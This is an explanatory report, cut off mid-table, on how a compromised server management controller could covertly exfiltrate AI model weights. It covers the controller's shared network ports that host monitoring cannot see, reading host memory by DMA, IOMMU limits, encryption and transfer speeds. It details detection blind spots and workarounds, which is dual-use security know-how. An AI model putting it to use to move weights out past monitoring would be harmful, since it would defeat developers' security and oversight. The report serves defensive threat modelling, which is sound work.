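# Server management networks as a covert route for stealing AI model weights

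## What is a baseboard management controller, and why does it matter for model weights?

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators run the server remotely, even when its main processor is off. Most servers contain one. The controller has its own processor, software and network connection, separate from the host (the server's main processors, memory, accelerators and operating system), so an administrator can still reach a server whose operating system has crashed. However, the software that organisations install on servers to detect theft runs on the host and does not record what the controller sends. An attacker who took over a controller could therefore, in principle, use it for exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of an organisation. For an AI developer, the data most worth protecting include a model's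 weights, the numbers that the model learns in training.

### What the controller does

Data centres hold thousands of servers, often far from the people who run them. The baseboard management controller lets administrators restart a hung server or load a new operating system remotely. They can also use it to switch the server on or off, or to open a remote console, which shows the server's screen and accepts keyboard and mouse input. They can attach a virtual disk, a file that the server treats as a USB drive and can start from, and install new firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. Administrators call this out-of-band management because it doesn't depend on the server's operating system.

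The controller also monitors the machine's temperatures, fan speeds, voltages and power draw. The server manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) says its controller also records logins, resets and configuration changes, and stores video of the server's screen from the last start-up or major fault.

To do all this, the controller has to be a computer itself. Frazelle's *Opening up the Baseboard Management Controller* describes a single chip, historically an ARM or SuperH design, with Ethernet links, flash memory that it boots from and several connections to the host. HD Moore's August 2026 conference talk, *Lights Out*, adds that the controller has its own working memory, copy of Linux and user accounts. Controllers usually run Linux, but the HPE firmware that Moore took apart runs on INTEGRITY, a commercial operating system for embedded devices, and is 24 megabytes in total.

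The controller draws on an auxiliary power supply that is live whenever the server has mains power, so it starts before the host and keeps running after the host shuts down. The US National Security Agency makes the same point in its advice on securing these devices (NSA, 2023), and according to Moore, only cutting the mains supply stops a controller. An administrator who shuts down a suspect server therefore leaves its controller running. Wiping the server doesn't help much either, because the controller's firmware and accounts are stored on a separate flash chip, which is unaffected by reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk.

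Administrators communicate with controllers over a management network, which is meant to be separate from the network that carries the servers' ordinary traffic. On some servers the controller has its own network port, and on others it shares the host's.

Two protocols are common on these networks. The Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), which dates from 1998, is a basic set of commands for jobs such as reading a temperature, switching the power or opening a text console. The standards body DMTF developed Redfish to replace IPMI for management over a network. Redfish does the same work and much more, using standard web technology. DMTF's *Redfish* (2018) attributes the change partly to IPMI's narrow set of shared commands, which left each manufacturer to add its own extensions. HPE now recommends Redfish and keeps IPMI for compatibility with older tools. Frazelle explains that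 IPMI's designers expected data-centre control networks to be segregated and trusted.

Five product families come up repeatedly in security research. Dell's controller is iDRAC, HPE's is iLO (Integrated Lights-Out), and Supermicro supplies one with its own servers. American Megatrends (AMI) makes MegaRAC, firmware that other manufacturers use in their machines, sometimes under their own brand names. OpenBMC is an open-source Linux distribution for management controllers. It began as two separate projects of the same name, one at Facebook in 2014 and one at IBM and Rackspace in 2015. They later merged, and the Linux Foundation took on the project with support from Google, Intel and Microsoft, among others.

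Servers built for AI have controllers too. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* says that the company's DGX H100, a server for training and running large models, relies on them.

### What weights are and where data centres hold them

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the parameters adjusted during training. The program that runs them is small by comparison. Training may take months on thousands of accelerators, but it produces a set of files that are easy to copy. Anyone with a copy and the code to run it can use the model. A model with one trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or one terabyte at one byte per parameter.

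A state might want a foreign developer's weights to avoid most of the expense of training a leading model, which takes scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and experienced staff. Having the weights would also free the state from the developer's control. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can filter and log their use and close their accounts. A state with the weights could run the model on private machines, train it further to strip out its refusals, or adapt it to military or intelligence work. It could also search the model for weaknesses to use against organisations that depend on it.

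To run a stolen model, the thief still needs accelerators and software that fits the model's design. The model also loses value as newer ones overtake it, so a theft that took a year would deliver a year-old model.

The management network is only one possible route to model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security company Irregular, summarises a report that the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote with the research institute RAND. The report lists 38 ways of attacking weights and estimates how feasible each would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations. It also sets out five levels of security that a developer might aim for. A capable state would presumably attack through the controller only if doing so offered an advantage that easier routes did not, most likely concealment.

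A data centre holds model weights in storage, in host memory and in accelerator memory. The lasting copy is in storage, either on drives inside a server or on a separate system that many servers read over the network. To start a model, software on the server typically reads the weights into host memory, the working memory of the server's main processors. It then copies them into accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the chips that do the model's arithmetic. The weights stay there while the model is answering requests.

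Some of these locations are more useful to a thief than others. Storage holds the complete model in an orderly form, though perhaps encrypted. The accelerator memory of any one machine may hold only part of it. A DGX H100 has eight accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total, so an operator has to split a one-terabyte model across at least two of these machines. Anyone copying the weights from accelerator memory would then need every piece and have to work out how they fit together.

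The controller has its own memory and flash, separate from this storage and memory. Both are far too small to hold a model of this size, so the controller could only pass the weights along in small portions as they arrived.

### Where host-based monitoring stops

Host-based monitoring is security software that runs on the host and records its processes, files and network connections. A common form is endpoint detection and response (EDR), in which a program called an agent runs on each server and reports to a central system, where analysts and automated rules look for suspicious patterns.

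The agent depends on the host's operating system for most of what it records. A program ordinarily has to call the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data over the network, and the agent logs these calls. If an unfamiliar program read a model's weight files and then connected to an address outside the company, both events would normally appear in the log, and the combination should raise an alarm.

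The controller sends data through its own operating system and network software, where the host's monitoring agent is not installed. Even when the controller shares the host's network port, its packets bypass the host's operating system, so the agent has nothing to log. According to InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026), endpoint detection, anti-malware and host-based monitoring operate above the controller's layer and may reveal little of what happens beneath the operating system.

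In June 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the NSA published guidance on protecting baseboard management controllers (CISA, 2023). Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* reproduces much of it. The agencies judged many standard protections ineffective at mitigating a compromised controller, including endpoint detection, anti-malware suites, intrusion detection systems and attestation by the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip used to verify which software a machine has started.

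Defenders have more options than that broad judgement suggests. Host-based monitoring misses what the controller transmits, but it may still catch an earlier step. If a program on the host reads the weights and passes them to the controller, an agent on the host can log the read. The same guidance notes that some newer endpoint tools can copy the controller's firmware for inspection. Comparing that copy with the manufacturer's version may reveal an implant, which is malicious code that gives an attacker lasting access, but it gives no information about traffic. Network switches sit outside the server and can count what the controller sends, provided that someone has configured them to do so and checks the results.

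Whether anyone monitors a controller's traffic depends partly on who is responsible for it. InfoQ observes that organisations often treat controllers as part of hardware management and leave them outside the main security programme. NVIDIA likewise reports that controllers often run outside traditional security monitoring. A company can therefore monitor every host thoroughly and still have nobody responsible for watching the controllers' traffic.

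### Four conditions for a theft

Stealing weights by this route requires four things at once:

- The attacker controls a controller, and can run code on it or direct what it does.
- The weights have a way to reach that controller from storage, host memory or accelerator memory.
- The controller can send data fast enough to move a useful amount before someone discovers the theft or the model goes out of date.
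- The data have an exit from the management network to somewhere the attacker can collect them, and nobody is watching that exit.

A defender needs to prevent only one of these. The theft would fail if the management network had no path to the outside, no matter how many controllers the attacker had compromised. It would also fail if the controllers had no access to the weights.

It is reasonable to assume that an attacker can compromise the controller. NVIDIA researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used AMI firmware package and built nine working exploits, and AMI then issued fixes. In August 2026 Moore reported 123 confirmed findings from a study of controller firmware, with 35 draft advisories covering eight vendors. *Lights Out BMC Research*, from runZero, the security company Moore founded, lists affected products in all five families described above. Attackers have also exploited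 such flaws in real intrusions.

This evidence shows that controllers have serious flaws, and that new ones keep turning up in products that researchers have studied for more than a decade. It does not show that an outsider could reach a controller inside a well-defended AI developer, where the attacker would first need a foothold on the management network, on a host or in the supply chain. Assuming that the attacker has compromised a controller is therefore generous, but it is still a sensible basis for planning against a state, which has the resources to look for an unknown flaw and wait for a chance to use it.

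An attacker who already controls the controller still needs access to the weights, enough speed to copy them out, and an unmonitored route out. Whether the attacker has these depends less on undiscovered flaws than on how the site has wired, configured and monitored its equipment.

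## How does a controller's traffic leave a server without the host seeing it?

A baseboard management controller creates its own network packets and sends them without going through the host's operating system. Depending on the server, the packets leave through either a dedicated network port, which only the controller uses, or a shared port, which also carries the host's traffic.

When a program on the host sends data, the operating system divides it into packets and passes them to the network card. The card sends them down a cable to a switch, a device that connects the machines on a local network. Packet captures, firewalls and security agents on the host all work somewhere between the program and the card. The controller's packets bypass these tools because they enter at the card itself if the port is shared, and never touch the card if the port is dedicated.

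### Dedicated ports

When a controller with a dedicated port sends a file to another machine, the controller's operating system divides the file into packets and marks each one with the controller's own addresses. The controller's network hardware then sends the packets over the cable from the dedicated port to a switch on the management network. The switch delivers them to a machine on the same network or passes them to a router. The host takes no part, so the transfer can continue even while the host is switched off.

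Early controllers all worked this way, according to Intel's *NC-SI Overview and Performance* (2013). Moore describes the arrangement as two cables, two switch ports and two policies, and says that people assume it when they draw network diagrams. The arrangement helps defenders because everything that arrives at the management switch port comes from the controller, so the operator can write strict rules for that port without interfering with the server's ordinary work.

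### Shared ports and NC-SI

A dedicated port requires a second cable and switch port for every server. Makers of network cards later added a sideband, a connection that lets the controller use the host's card and cable. Intel says early sidebands generally ran over SMBus, a slow connection between components inside the server. Each manufacturer had its own protocol, so engineers had to write different code for different cards.

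In 2009 DMTF published the Network Controller Sideband Interface (NC-SI), a standard that lets a controller send and receive traffic through the host's network card. In 2013 Intel called it the management interface of choice. In spring 2026 DMTF still listed version 1.2.0, from August 2023, as current.

With a shared port, the controller prepares each packet as before but sends it over a short link on the motherboard to the host's network card. The card checks the packet and sends it through the server's ordinary cable, among the host's own packets. Replies return on the same cable, and the card picks out those addressed to the controller.

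DMTF's *Network Controller Sideband Interface (NC-SI) Specification* defines two kinds of traffic on the link. Control packets carry commands from the controller to the card, such as a check of the card's network connection, along with the card's replies and alerts. Pass-through packets carry the controller's communication with the outside network, so stolen data would have to travel in these.

The card distinguishes control packets from pass-through traffic by their EtherType, a two-byte number near the start of an Ethernet packet that identifies its contents. Control packets have the EtherType 0x88F8 and go no further than the card. The card treats a packet with any other EtherType as pass-through traffic.

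The card also filters packets by hardware address (also called a MAC address), a number that identifies a network interface on the local network. Each packet carries the addresses of its sender and recipient. The controller has a different address from the host, even when they share a port. Before forwarding an outgoing packet, the card checks that the sender's address matches one that the controller has registered. It delivers incoming packets to the controller if the recipient's address matches.

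Another filter uses virtual LANs (VLANs), which let several separate networks run over the same cables and switches. A packet can carry a tag with the number of its VLAN, and switches keep packets with different tags apart. An operator might put the servers' ordinary traffic on VLAN 10 and the management network on VLAN 20. The controller can configure the card to deliver only packets with a particular tag, or to accept untagged packets as well. It can also set whether the card delivers broadcasts, which are packets addressed to every machine on the local network.

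These filters keep the host's traffic and the controller's from getting mixed up, but they offer little protection against a compromised controller, because the controller configures them. When the card starts up, it does not send the controller's packets to the network until the controller enables transmission. After that, the check on outgoing packets covers the sender's address but does not restrict where the packets go or how much data the controller sends.

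The link is slow by data-centre standards. It has two data wires in each direction, and each wire carries one bit per cycle of a 50-megahertz clock. The nominal speed is therefore 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) per second in each direction, though real controllers fell short of this in Intel's tests. The electrical design supports up to four network cards on one link, so a controller in a server with several cards may have more than one route out of the server, but the cards share the link's capacity.

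NVIDIA's *NC-SI Interface* describes a board that uses BlueField, a network card with its own processors. The card's ports run at 100 gigabits per second, while the controller's link to the card runs at 100 megabits per second. Even at the link's full speed, the controller would use only 0.1% of a port's capacity, so the server's users would be unlikely to notice a slowdown.

The controller on this board also has a separate management port, so a single server can have both kinds of connection. The shared connection depends on the server's ordinary network link. If the card's fast ports are down, the controller cannot obtain an IP address through NC-SI. An operator who disconnects the server from its main network therefore cuts off the shared connection but leaves the management port working.

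### Alternatives to the 100 Mbps link

NC-SI traffic can also travel over other connections inside the server. DMTF's *NC-SI over MCTP Binding Specification* (2024) describes how to send it using the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP), a common message format for a server's components. MCTP messages can travel over connections such as SMBus, USB and PCIe, the fast connection the host uses for its own network cards and accelerators. DMTF published a new version of its rules for MCTP over PCIe in February 2026.

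Each connection used for this purpose must support control packets, but support for pass-through packets is optional. A card might accept commands over SMBus but carry the controller's network traffic only over PCIe. The controller can also switch connections. DMTF gives the example of moving from SMBus to PCIe to gain bandwidth, or back to SMBus when a change in the server's power state makes PCIe unavailable. Shutting down the host could therefore slow or stop a controller that was sending over PCIe, but not one with a dedicated port.

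Even over PCIe, the controller's packets travel to and from the card as management messages, separately from the packets that the host's driver sends, so they are not visible to the host's network software.

DMTF lets manufacturers decide how to control the rate of pass-through traffic over MCTP. PCIe is much faster than 100 Mbps, so the limit would probably come from the controller's processor, the card or the firmware. A defender therefore can't assume that 100 Mbps is the maximum for every shared port, and needs to know which connection a particular server uses before estimating how quickly it could leak data.

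### What the host can see

Tools on the host show almost the same information about the controller's traffic with either kind of port, and the main difference is at the switch.

| Where the defender looks | Dedicated port | Shared port |
|---|---|---|
| Packet capture on the host | None of the controller's packets | None of the packets that the controller sends to the network, though possibly some addressed to it |
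| Firewall on the host | Cannot block the traffic | Cannot block the traffic |
| Security agent on the host | No program or connection to log | No program or connection to log |
| Network switch | All the controller's packets, on their own port | All the controller's packets, on the same port as the host's |

A packet capture on the host copies packets as they pass between the operating system and the network card. The controller's packets don't take this path. They leave either through a dedicated port or through a shared network card, which receives them directly from the controller and sends them out to the cable. An administrator could therefore run a capture on the server's busiest network interface throughout a theft and find nothing unusual.

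DMTF intends NC-SI to operate independently of the card's work for the host. The specification describes the sideband as "not specified to be visible" through the card's connection to the host, but this does not forbid a manufacturer from giving the host some information. The card counts the pass-through packets it handles, and the controller can retrieve the totals. The standard does not require manufacturers to let the host's driver read these totals too, but if one did, an agent could use them to roughly estimate the controller's traffic.

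A packet capture on the host may still pick up signs that a controller is using the same port. Before another machine contacts the controller, it often broadcasts a request for the controller's hardware address, and the host may receive that broadcast too. Whether the host also receives packets addressed only to the controller depends on the card and its settings. These traces could reveal that the controller exists, but not what it was sending.

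The host's firewall also doesn't see the controller's traffic, because it applies its rules inside the host's operating system. It can stop a program on the host from contacting an outside address, but it can't stop the controller from contacting the same address. A security agent on the host can't link the traffic to a program, because the controller is a separate computer.

Rogers explains in *Network Security* that administrators on the host can query the controller for its network settings. The reply usually includes the controller's IP address and any VLAN it uses. This is useful for compiling an inventory of healthy machines, but a compromised controller could return false information because the reply comes from the controller itself.

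NC-SI lets the network card alert the controller to changes that could affect the connection, including when the host's operating system loads or unloads its network driver. The specification has no matching alert to the host for when the controller starts sending data.

### How covert is the traffic?

The traffic is hidden only from the host. To the rest of the network, the controller looks like any other machine. DMTF specifies that NC-SI, seen from outside, should "behave and operate like a standard Ethernet Interface". Every packet has to cross a switch, and it carries the sender's hardware address and the controller's IP address.

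A typical managed switch keeps a table of the hardware addresses it has found on each port and counts the bytes that pass through. Many switches and routers can also produce flow records, which summarise the source, destination, size and time of transfers without storing their content. An attacker could encrypt stolen weights to conceal what they were from anyone who intercepted them, but this would not hide the volume of data or the address the controller sent it to.

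A large transfer should be easiest to notice on a dedicated port, where the switch counts only the controller's traffic. Controllers normally send very little. Intel found that a continuous series of requests and replies used about 0.06 Mbps, so an upload of terabytes would stand out even on a simple graph of the port's traffic.

On a shared port, the same upload would be harder to pick out from the total. If a server sends an average of 10 Gbps and its controller adds 100 Mbps, the port's traffic rises by 1%, well within the normal variation of a busy server. Flow records that list the controller's IP address separately would still show the upload clearly, but the defender would need to collect them and know which addresses belong to controllers.

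Hardware addresses can help identify a controller's traffic. If two addresses appear on a switch port that should serve one physical server, the second may belong to a controller. It may also belong to a virtual machine, a software-based computer running on the host, so the operator would have to check it against an inventory. Even a match would not prove which device sent a packet, because the controller sets the address it registers with the card. Checking addresses and port totals together would be safer.

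### Access rules and the choice of port

Sharing a port can also change where the controller's traffic is allowed to go. Switches and routers use sets of rules called access control lists to decide which traffic to permit. With a dedicated port, an operator can apply one list to the server and a much stricter one to the controller. Moore points out that a shared port has one list, written for the server, which also applies to the controller's traffic.

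A server that downloads software from the internet may have access rules that allow connections to a wide range of outside addresses. If the controller uses the same port as the server and the rules apply to everything on that port, the controller can reach those addresses too. The operator may have intended to keep all controllers off the internet and may believe that a separate management network does so.

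How much access the controller gains depends on how the operator wrote the rules. The controller has its own IP address, so a rule that permits only the server's exact address would not cover it, but a rule that permits a whole subnet (a block of neighbouring IP addresses) could well cover both. NVIDIA says the controller's NC-SI connection on the BlueField board is on the same subnet as the card's first active port, so a rule for that subnet would apply to both the host and the controller.

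An operator can separate the controller's traffic from the host's by putting the controller on its own VLAN. The server's cable then carries two networks, and the switch can apply different rules to each. Rogers says many sites deliver their management network this way, with the controller adding the VLAN tag to its own packets.

This solution has a weakness, because the host also uses the switch port, which has to accept packets with the management tag. Rogers explains that an attacker who controls the host's operating system could join the management network without impersonating the controller. From there the attacker could try to reach other servers' controllers. Sharing a port can expose the management network to the host, as well as giving the controller the server's access. Rogers considers shared ports unacceptable for this reason, and the security agencies' advice also favours keeping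 the management network separate from the host.

It is not always obvious which kind of port a controller is using. The same controller chip can support both kinds, and according to Moore the board's designer chooses the wiring years before anyone plans the network. Where a board has both, the choice is often a software setting. Moore reports that a management command can change this setting and requires an administrator account on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco equipment. On Huawei equipment, the less privileged operator level is enough.

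A site's records may therefore list its controllers as using dedicated ports when some no longer do. An attacker who had taken over a controller could presumably move it to the shared port, if the server had the necessary wiring. This could take the controller from a tightly restricted network to one with much broader access.

The change would leave signs on the network. The controller would stop communicating through the management switch, and its traffic would appear on the server's ordinary port. Administrators who regularly connect to it might be unable to reach it at its usual address. An operator can look for these changes by comparing the switches' address tables with the site's inventory, without relying on the controller's own reports.

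### The internal link between host and controller

Many servers also have a network connection between the host and the controller inside the chassis. Moore says it exists alongside both dedicated and shared ports and uses addresses beginning with 169.254. Routers do not forward packets sent to these link-local addresses, so they work only between directly connected machines. Administrators can use the link to manage the controller from the server's own operating system.

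DMTF's NC-SI specification also allows pass-through packets to travel between the controller and the host through the network card, as well as between the controller and the outside network.

Unlike traffic on the external ports, this internal traffic is visible to the host but not to the switch, because the packets stay inside the server and one end of the connection is in the host's operating system. A packet capture on the right interface would show the traffic, a firewall on the host could restrict it, and a security agent could log the program using it. Defenders may overlook the link if they monitor only the interfaces that lead to the data centre's network.

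Rogers notes that a controller with no internet access of its own could still reach the internet through a compromised host. But packets sent to the host over the internal link would have to cross its operating system and leave as the host's own traffic, so the attacker would lose the concealment that made the controller attractive.

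## How could weights reach the controller in the first place?

In normal operation, the controller has no copy of the model's weights, so an attacker would first have to move them there from storage, host memory or accelerator memory. Malicious software on the host could read the weights and pass them to the controller, but host-based monitoring might detect this. On some servers, the controller could instead read host memory directly, which might produce no events for the host's operating system to record.

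### The connections inside the server

Hosts and controllers share several connections because the controller has to imitate a keyboard, supply a video display, answer commands and accept new firmware. Arm's *Server Base Manageability Requirements* (2024) lists PCIe, USB and SMBus links for servers that use Arm processor designs. The table gives the nominal speed of each common connection and how long it would take to transfer one terabyte at that speed.

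| Connection | Normal use | Nominal speed | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMBus | Short commands and sensor readings | 0.1 to 1 Mbps | 3 months to 2.5 years |
| LPC, or its successor eSPI | Commands between the operating system and the controller | About 130 to 260 Mbps | 8 to 17 hours |
| USB 2.0 | Virtual keyboard, mouse and disks | 480 Mbps | 4.6 hours |
| Internal network link | Managing the controller from the host | Up to 480 Mbps where it runs over USB 2.0 | 4.6 hours |
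| PCIe, one lane | Video display and, on some designs, shared memory | 2 to 4 Gbps | 33 to 67 minutes |

The internal network link often doesn't use a separate cable. According to Iooss's slides for *iDRACKAR* (2019), Dell's iDRAC 8 controller creates the link by imitating a USB network adapter, so the link can be no faster than the underlying USB connection.

A PCIe device inside iDRAC 8 has a single first-generation lane. The AST2600, a controller chip from the Taiwanese company ASPEED, has one second-generation lane, according to *ASPEED AST2600* (2023) in the hobbyist catalogue VGA Museum. Its successor, the AST2700, has fourth-generation PCIe and USB 3.2, according to ASPEED's *Server Management*. DMTF is also standardising faster management links. Its *MCTP and PLDM Enhacements for OCP Use Cases* lists new ways to carry management messages over USB and through shared memory.

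### When host software passes the data across

Software can transfer data over these links far more slowly than their nominal speeds. The best public measurements come from engineers working on OpenBMC's tool for sending new firmware from the host to the controller. In Sung (2019), *phosphor-ipmi-flash*, a Lenovo engineer reports that a 32-megabyte image took about 30 minutes over eSPI on an AST2500, because the chip accepted only 256 bytes per write. That is roughly 18 kilobytes per second, less than a thousandth of the nominal speed, and at that rate a terabyte would take more than 20 months.

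Ordinary IPMI commands are not much faster. *Supporting new interfaces in phosphor-ipmi-flash* (Jeffery, 2021) is a reply to a developer who had found a limit of about 120 commands per second. If each command carried 256 bytes, transferring a terabyte would take just over a year.

PCIe alone does not make the transfer fast. Another message in *Supporting new interfaces in phosphor-ipmi-flash* proposes a four-kilobyte shared memory area. The host fills it, sends an IPMI command, waits for the controller to copy the contents, and repeats. At 120 commands per second, this would move about half a megabyte per second, so a terabyte would take more than three weeks, although the connection could nominally carry it in about an hour.

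These engineers were moving firmware images of a few dozen megabytes and had little reason to design for terabytes. An attacker running code on both computers could write faster transfer software, or use the internal network link, which carries ordinary network traffic and doesn't need a separate command for each small piece of data. On that link, the limit would more likely be the controller's processor or its connection to the outside network.

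Some controllers also give the host direct access to their memory. Chamorro and Weekly, in *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, describe a flaw in the AST2400 and AST2500 that lets software on the host read and write any of the controller's memory. Moore says the AST2600 also ships with this kind of access enabled, though firmware can switch it off. The AST2600's standard PCIe interface gives the host much less access. Layet (2026), in *soc*, a discussion of a proposed Linux driver, lists a handful of small interfaces that the host can reach, each of which the controller must first enable. This restriction protects a healthy controller from a compromised host, but it offers little protection when the same attacker controls both, because the compromised controller can enable whatever the host needs.

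A security agent may log both a program's read of the weight files and the same program's use of the internal network link, a virtual USB disk or the driver that communicates with the controller. The read alone may not look suspicious, since the program that serves the model reads the same files every time it starts. Heavy use of a connection to the controller should be much rarer, because a server has few legitimate reasons to send gigabytes to its controller. Cloudflare restricts which applications on its hosts may call the controller at all.

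An attacker with full control of the host might disable the agent or feed it false information. They could also try to send the weights out through the host's own network connection, without using the controller. The controller is useful to them mainly because it hides the transfer out of the server or can reach networks that the host cannot.

### When the controller reads host memory

Many devices in a server can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write host memory without the processor copying the data. Network cards and storage drives depend on DMA for speed. A controller with the same ability could copy data out of host memory without any program on the host opening a file or making a connection.

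*Subverting your server through its BMC* (Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny, 2018) describes HPE's iLO 4, the controller in Gen8 and Gen9 servers. The controller's chip connects directly to the server's PCIe bus, and the researchers had already used that access to take over the host's operating system from the controller.

iLO 4 can map only 16 megabytes of host memory into its own at a time, according to 2018 slides from Synacktiv, the French security company where Périgaud worked. Reading a one-terabyte model would take about 60,000 such mappings. Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device* describes a proof of concept that read host memory at about 1 megabyte per second, or between 11 and 12 days per terabyte. Synacktiv said that the web requests it used slowed the reads and that better code would be faster, so this speed is not a maximum.

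The host's role, if any, is less clear. Moore says in one set of slides that the reading needs no agent on the host and is invisible to the operating system, but in another that HPE's driver on the host enables full access to memory. The difference matters to defenders because they can detect or remove a driver.

The evidence for Dell's controllers is weaker than a summary in Moore's slides suggests. Moore credits iDRAC with the same reach as iLO 4, citing Iooss (2019), *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller’s Kind Approach to the RAM*, a study of an iDRAC 8 carried out at ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency. Iooss examined the virtual USB devices, the graphics connection, a programmable logic chip and a hidden PCIe device, and found no direct route to host memory. One small processor near the PCIe bus remained unexplained. In the later slides, Iooss judged it probable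 that an attacker could use this processor to read memory, but did not demonstrate it. Iooss also expected much of the analysis not to apply to iDRAC 9, which has a different design.

Moore's 2026 results on ASPEED's chips are partial, and Moore describes the technique as difficult and still in progress. The AST2400 and AST2500 can reach only the first 4 gibibytes of the host's physical memory. That is about 0.2% of the memory on a server with two terabytes, and the operating system has no particular reason to put the weights there.

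On the AST2600, Moore found a path over eSPI that can write to any address in host memory but cannot read from it. A controller restricted to writing cannot collect weights directly, but it might be able to alter software running on the host, which could then read the weights and send them to the controller. The host would again be doing the reading, so an agent there would have some chance of recording it.

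Even a controller that reads all of host memory can copy the weights only while they are there. Serving software often keeps them in host memory only while loading them onto the accelerators. The operating system may keep a copy of recently read files in spare memory, but it can discard that copy whenever a program needs the space. At 1 megabyte per second, the data could disappear long before the controller finished copying it. During training, the weights change with every update, so a copy made over several days would mix many versions.

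Instead of reading host memory, a controller can restart the server. Iooss notes that a compromised controller can boot the machine into an operating system of the attacker's choice, using the same virtual disk that administrators use for repairs. That system could read the server's local drives without the usual security agent running. But the server would be out of service during the copying, which should trigger an alert within minutes in a large AI cluster. The attacker would also need valid credentials to read weights kept on a separate storage system.

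### How the IOMMU limits direct reading

The main defence against unwanted DMA is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which restricts the parts of host memory each device can access. The operating system gives it a table of permitted addresses for each device. The IOMMU blocks requests for any other address, and the system can log the blocked requests. If the table allows the controller only a small buffer for its own work, the controller cannot read weights elsewhere in memory.

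According to Moore, the IOMMU still applies to DMA from the AST2400 and AST2500, and can substantially affect whether an attack works. Its protection depends on how the operator configures the server. Some operators switch the IOMMU off, or let trusted devices bypass it, because address translation can slow transfers between accelerators, network cards and storage. Operators of AI clusters have more reason than most to do this.

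The controller may also be able to weaken the protection, because it can install firmware on the host, and Moore reports that changes to the host's firmware or start-up settings can leave the IOMMU disabled. A defender therefore needs to confirm that the IOMMU is active each time the server starts, and shouldn't rely on the controller's report of the settings.

### Accelerator memory and divided models

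A running model's weights stay in accelerator memory, and a controller that can read host memory cannot necessarily read accelerator memory. To read the weights directly, the controller would need the accelerator to expose its memory over PCIe, and would need permission to send requests to it. Otherwise, a program on the host would have to copy the weights back to host memory. The work on iLO 4, iDRAC 8 and ASPEED chips described above concerns host memory. Controllers often have a management connection to the accelerators, but it normally carries temperatures, error reports and firmware, not the contents of memory.

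When a large model is split across several servers, an attacker copying it from memory would have to compromise the controller of every server that held a necessary part. The operator may put different layers on different servers, or divide the weights within each layer among them. The software that serves the model contains this layout, but the controllers do not.

Dividing the model helps the attacker in one way, because several controllers can send parts of it at the same time. If 16 servers each hold one-sixteenth of a one-terabyte model, each controller needs to move only 62.5 gigabytes. At the 1 megabyte per second measured on iLO 4, that would take about 17 hours, compared with more than 11 days through a single controller. However, each additional compromised device gives the operator another chance to notice. An attacker with access to the stored files needs only one server that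 can read the complete model.

### Why the controller has to stream the data

Controllers have too little storage to collect a whole model and send it later. The iDRAC 8 that Iooss studied gave its operating system about 234 megabytes of memory, roughly 1/4,000 the size of a one-terabyte model. Even the 2 gigabytes that VGA Museum lists as the maximum for AST2600 cards would hold only 0.2% of that model.

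The controller has to pass the weights along as they arrive, so the transfer can go no faster than its slowest step. On iLO 4, with the published proof of concept, the slowest step is reading memory, which runs at 1 megabyte per second, well below the 12.5 megabytes per second of a nominal 100 Mbps NC-SI link. The command interfaces are even slower than reading memory. If host software used the internal network link instead, the controller could probably receive data faster than it could send it over that NC-SI link.

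Streaming also requires a working outbound connection throughout the theft. If an operator blocks the controller's traffic, its memory fills within seconds or minutes and collection has to stop. The attacker can't store the whole model on the controller and send it later.

Newer hardware could relax this limit. ASPEED says the AST2700 supports UFS, a type of flash storage common in phones, and a single UFS chip can hold hundreds of gigabytes. A server maker would have little reason to give a management controller that much storage, but buyers can check the specification.

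### What encryption protects

Encryption makes weight files on a drive useless without the key. It would defeat a controller that restarted the server into a different operating system and copied its disks, as long as that system could not get the key. Some servers release the key only after a security chip has checked the start-up software, so an unfamiliar system would not receive it.

The protection ends when the host decrypts the files for use. The weights are then readable in host memory, and the key may be there too. The key is much easier to steal than the model because it is only a few dozen bytes long, so even a slow connection can carry it in an instant. In *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4*, Czarny, Gazet and colleagues used the iLO 4 controller's access to host memory to recover a key for a benign purpose. The malware NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in June 2017, had encrypted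 victims' disks but left the key in memory. An attacker who obtained a key this way would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, but could get that from elsewhere, such as a backup. Keeping the key in a separate hardware module, which decrypts data without releasing the key, reduces this risk but leaves the decrypted weights in memory.

Confidential computing extends encryption to data in use. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the rest of the system cannot access, including the host operating system and any attached devices. A controller that read this memory would get scrambled data. NVIDIA's H100 and later accelerators have a corresponding mode that blocks outside access to accelerator memory and encrypts data crossing the PCIe connection. The model's owner can also keep the weights encrypted until the hardware has produced a signed record of the software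 it has loaded, a check called remote attestation.

Used throughout, this would block most of the ways a controller could read weights without help from the host. It does not protect against malicious code inside the virtual machine, where the serving software has to work with the decrypted model. Such code could read the weights and send them out in a form that only the attacker could decode. The same encryption would stop a security agent outside the virtual machine from inspecting what the code was doing, so the operator would need monitoring inside it as well. If the operator first decrypts the weights on an ordinary server, for example to convert their format, a controller there could read them before the protection began.

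## How fast can a controller send data, and how long would a model take?

In the most detailed public test, from 2013, controllers sent about 70 Mbps over NC-SI, fast enough to send a terabyte of weights in about 32 hours once the weights had reached the controller. Newer controllers are somewhat faster, and a dedicated port can avoid the 100 Mbps ceiling of the usual NC-SI link. A controller that sent a whole model within days would be sending far more data than ordinary management traffic requires.

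### The controllers' processors

ASPEED's chips are the easiest to compare because engineers have published figures for several generations. Almost every server contains one, according to ServeTheHome's *This is the ASPEED AST2700 Next-Gen BMC* (2025). Lin, in *[PULL 18/19] docs:aspeed*, lists the chips' main processors in documentation for QEMU, a program that imitates other computers' hardware.

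| Chip | Main processor | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| AST2400 | One ARM926EJ-S core | 400 MHz |
| AST2500 | One ARM1176JZS core | 800 MHz |
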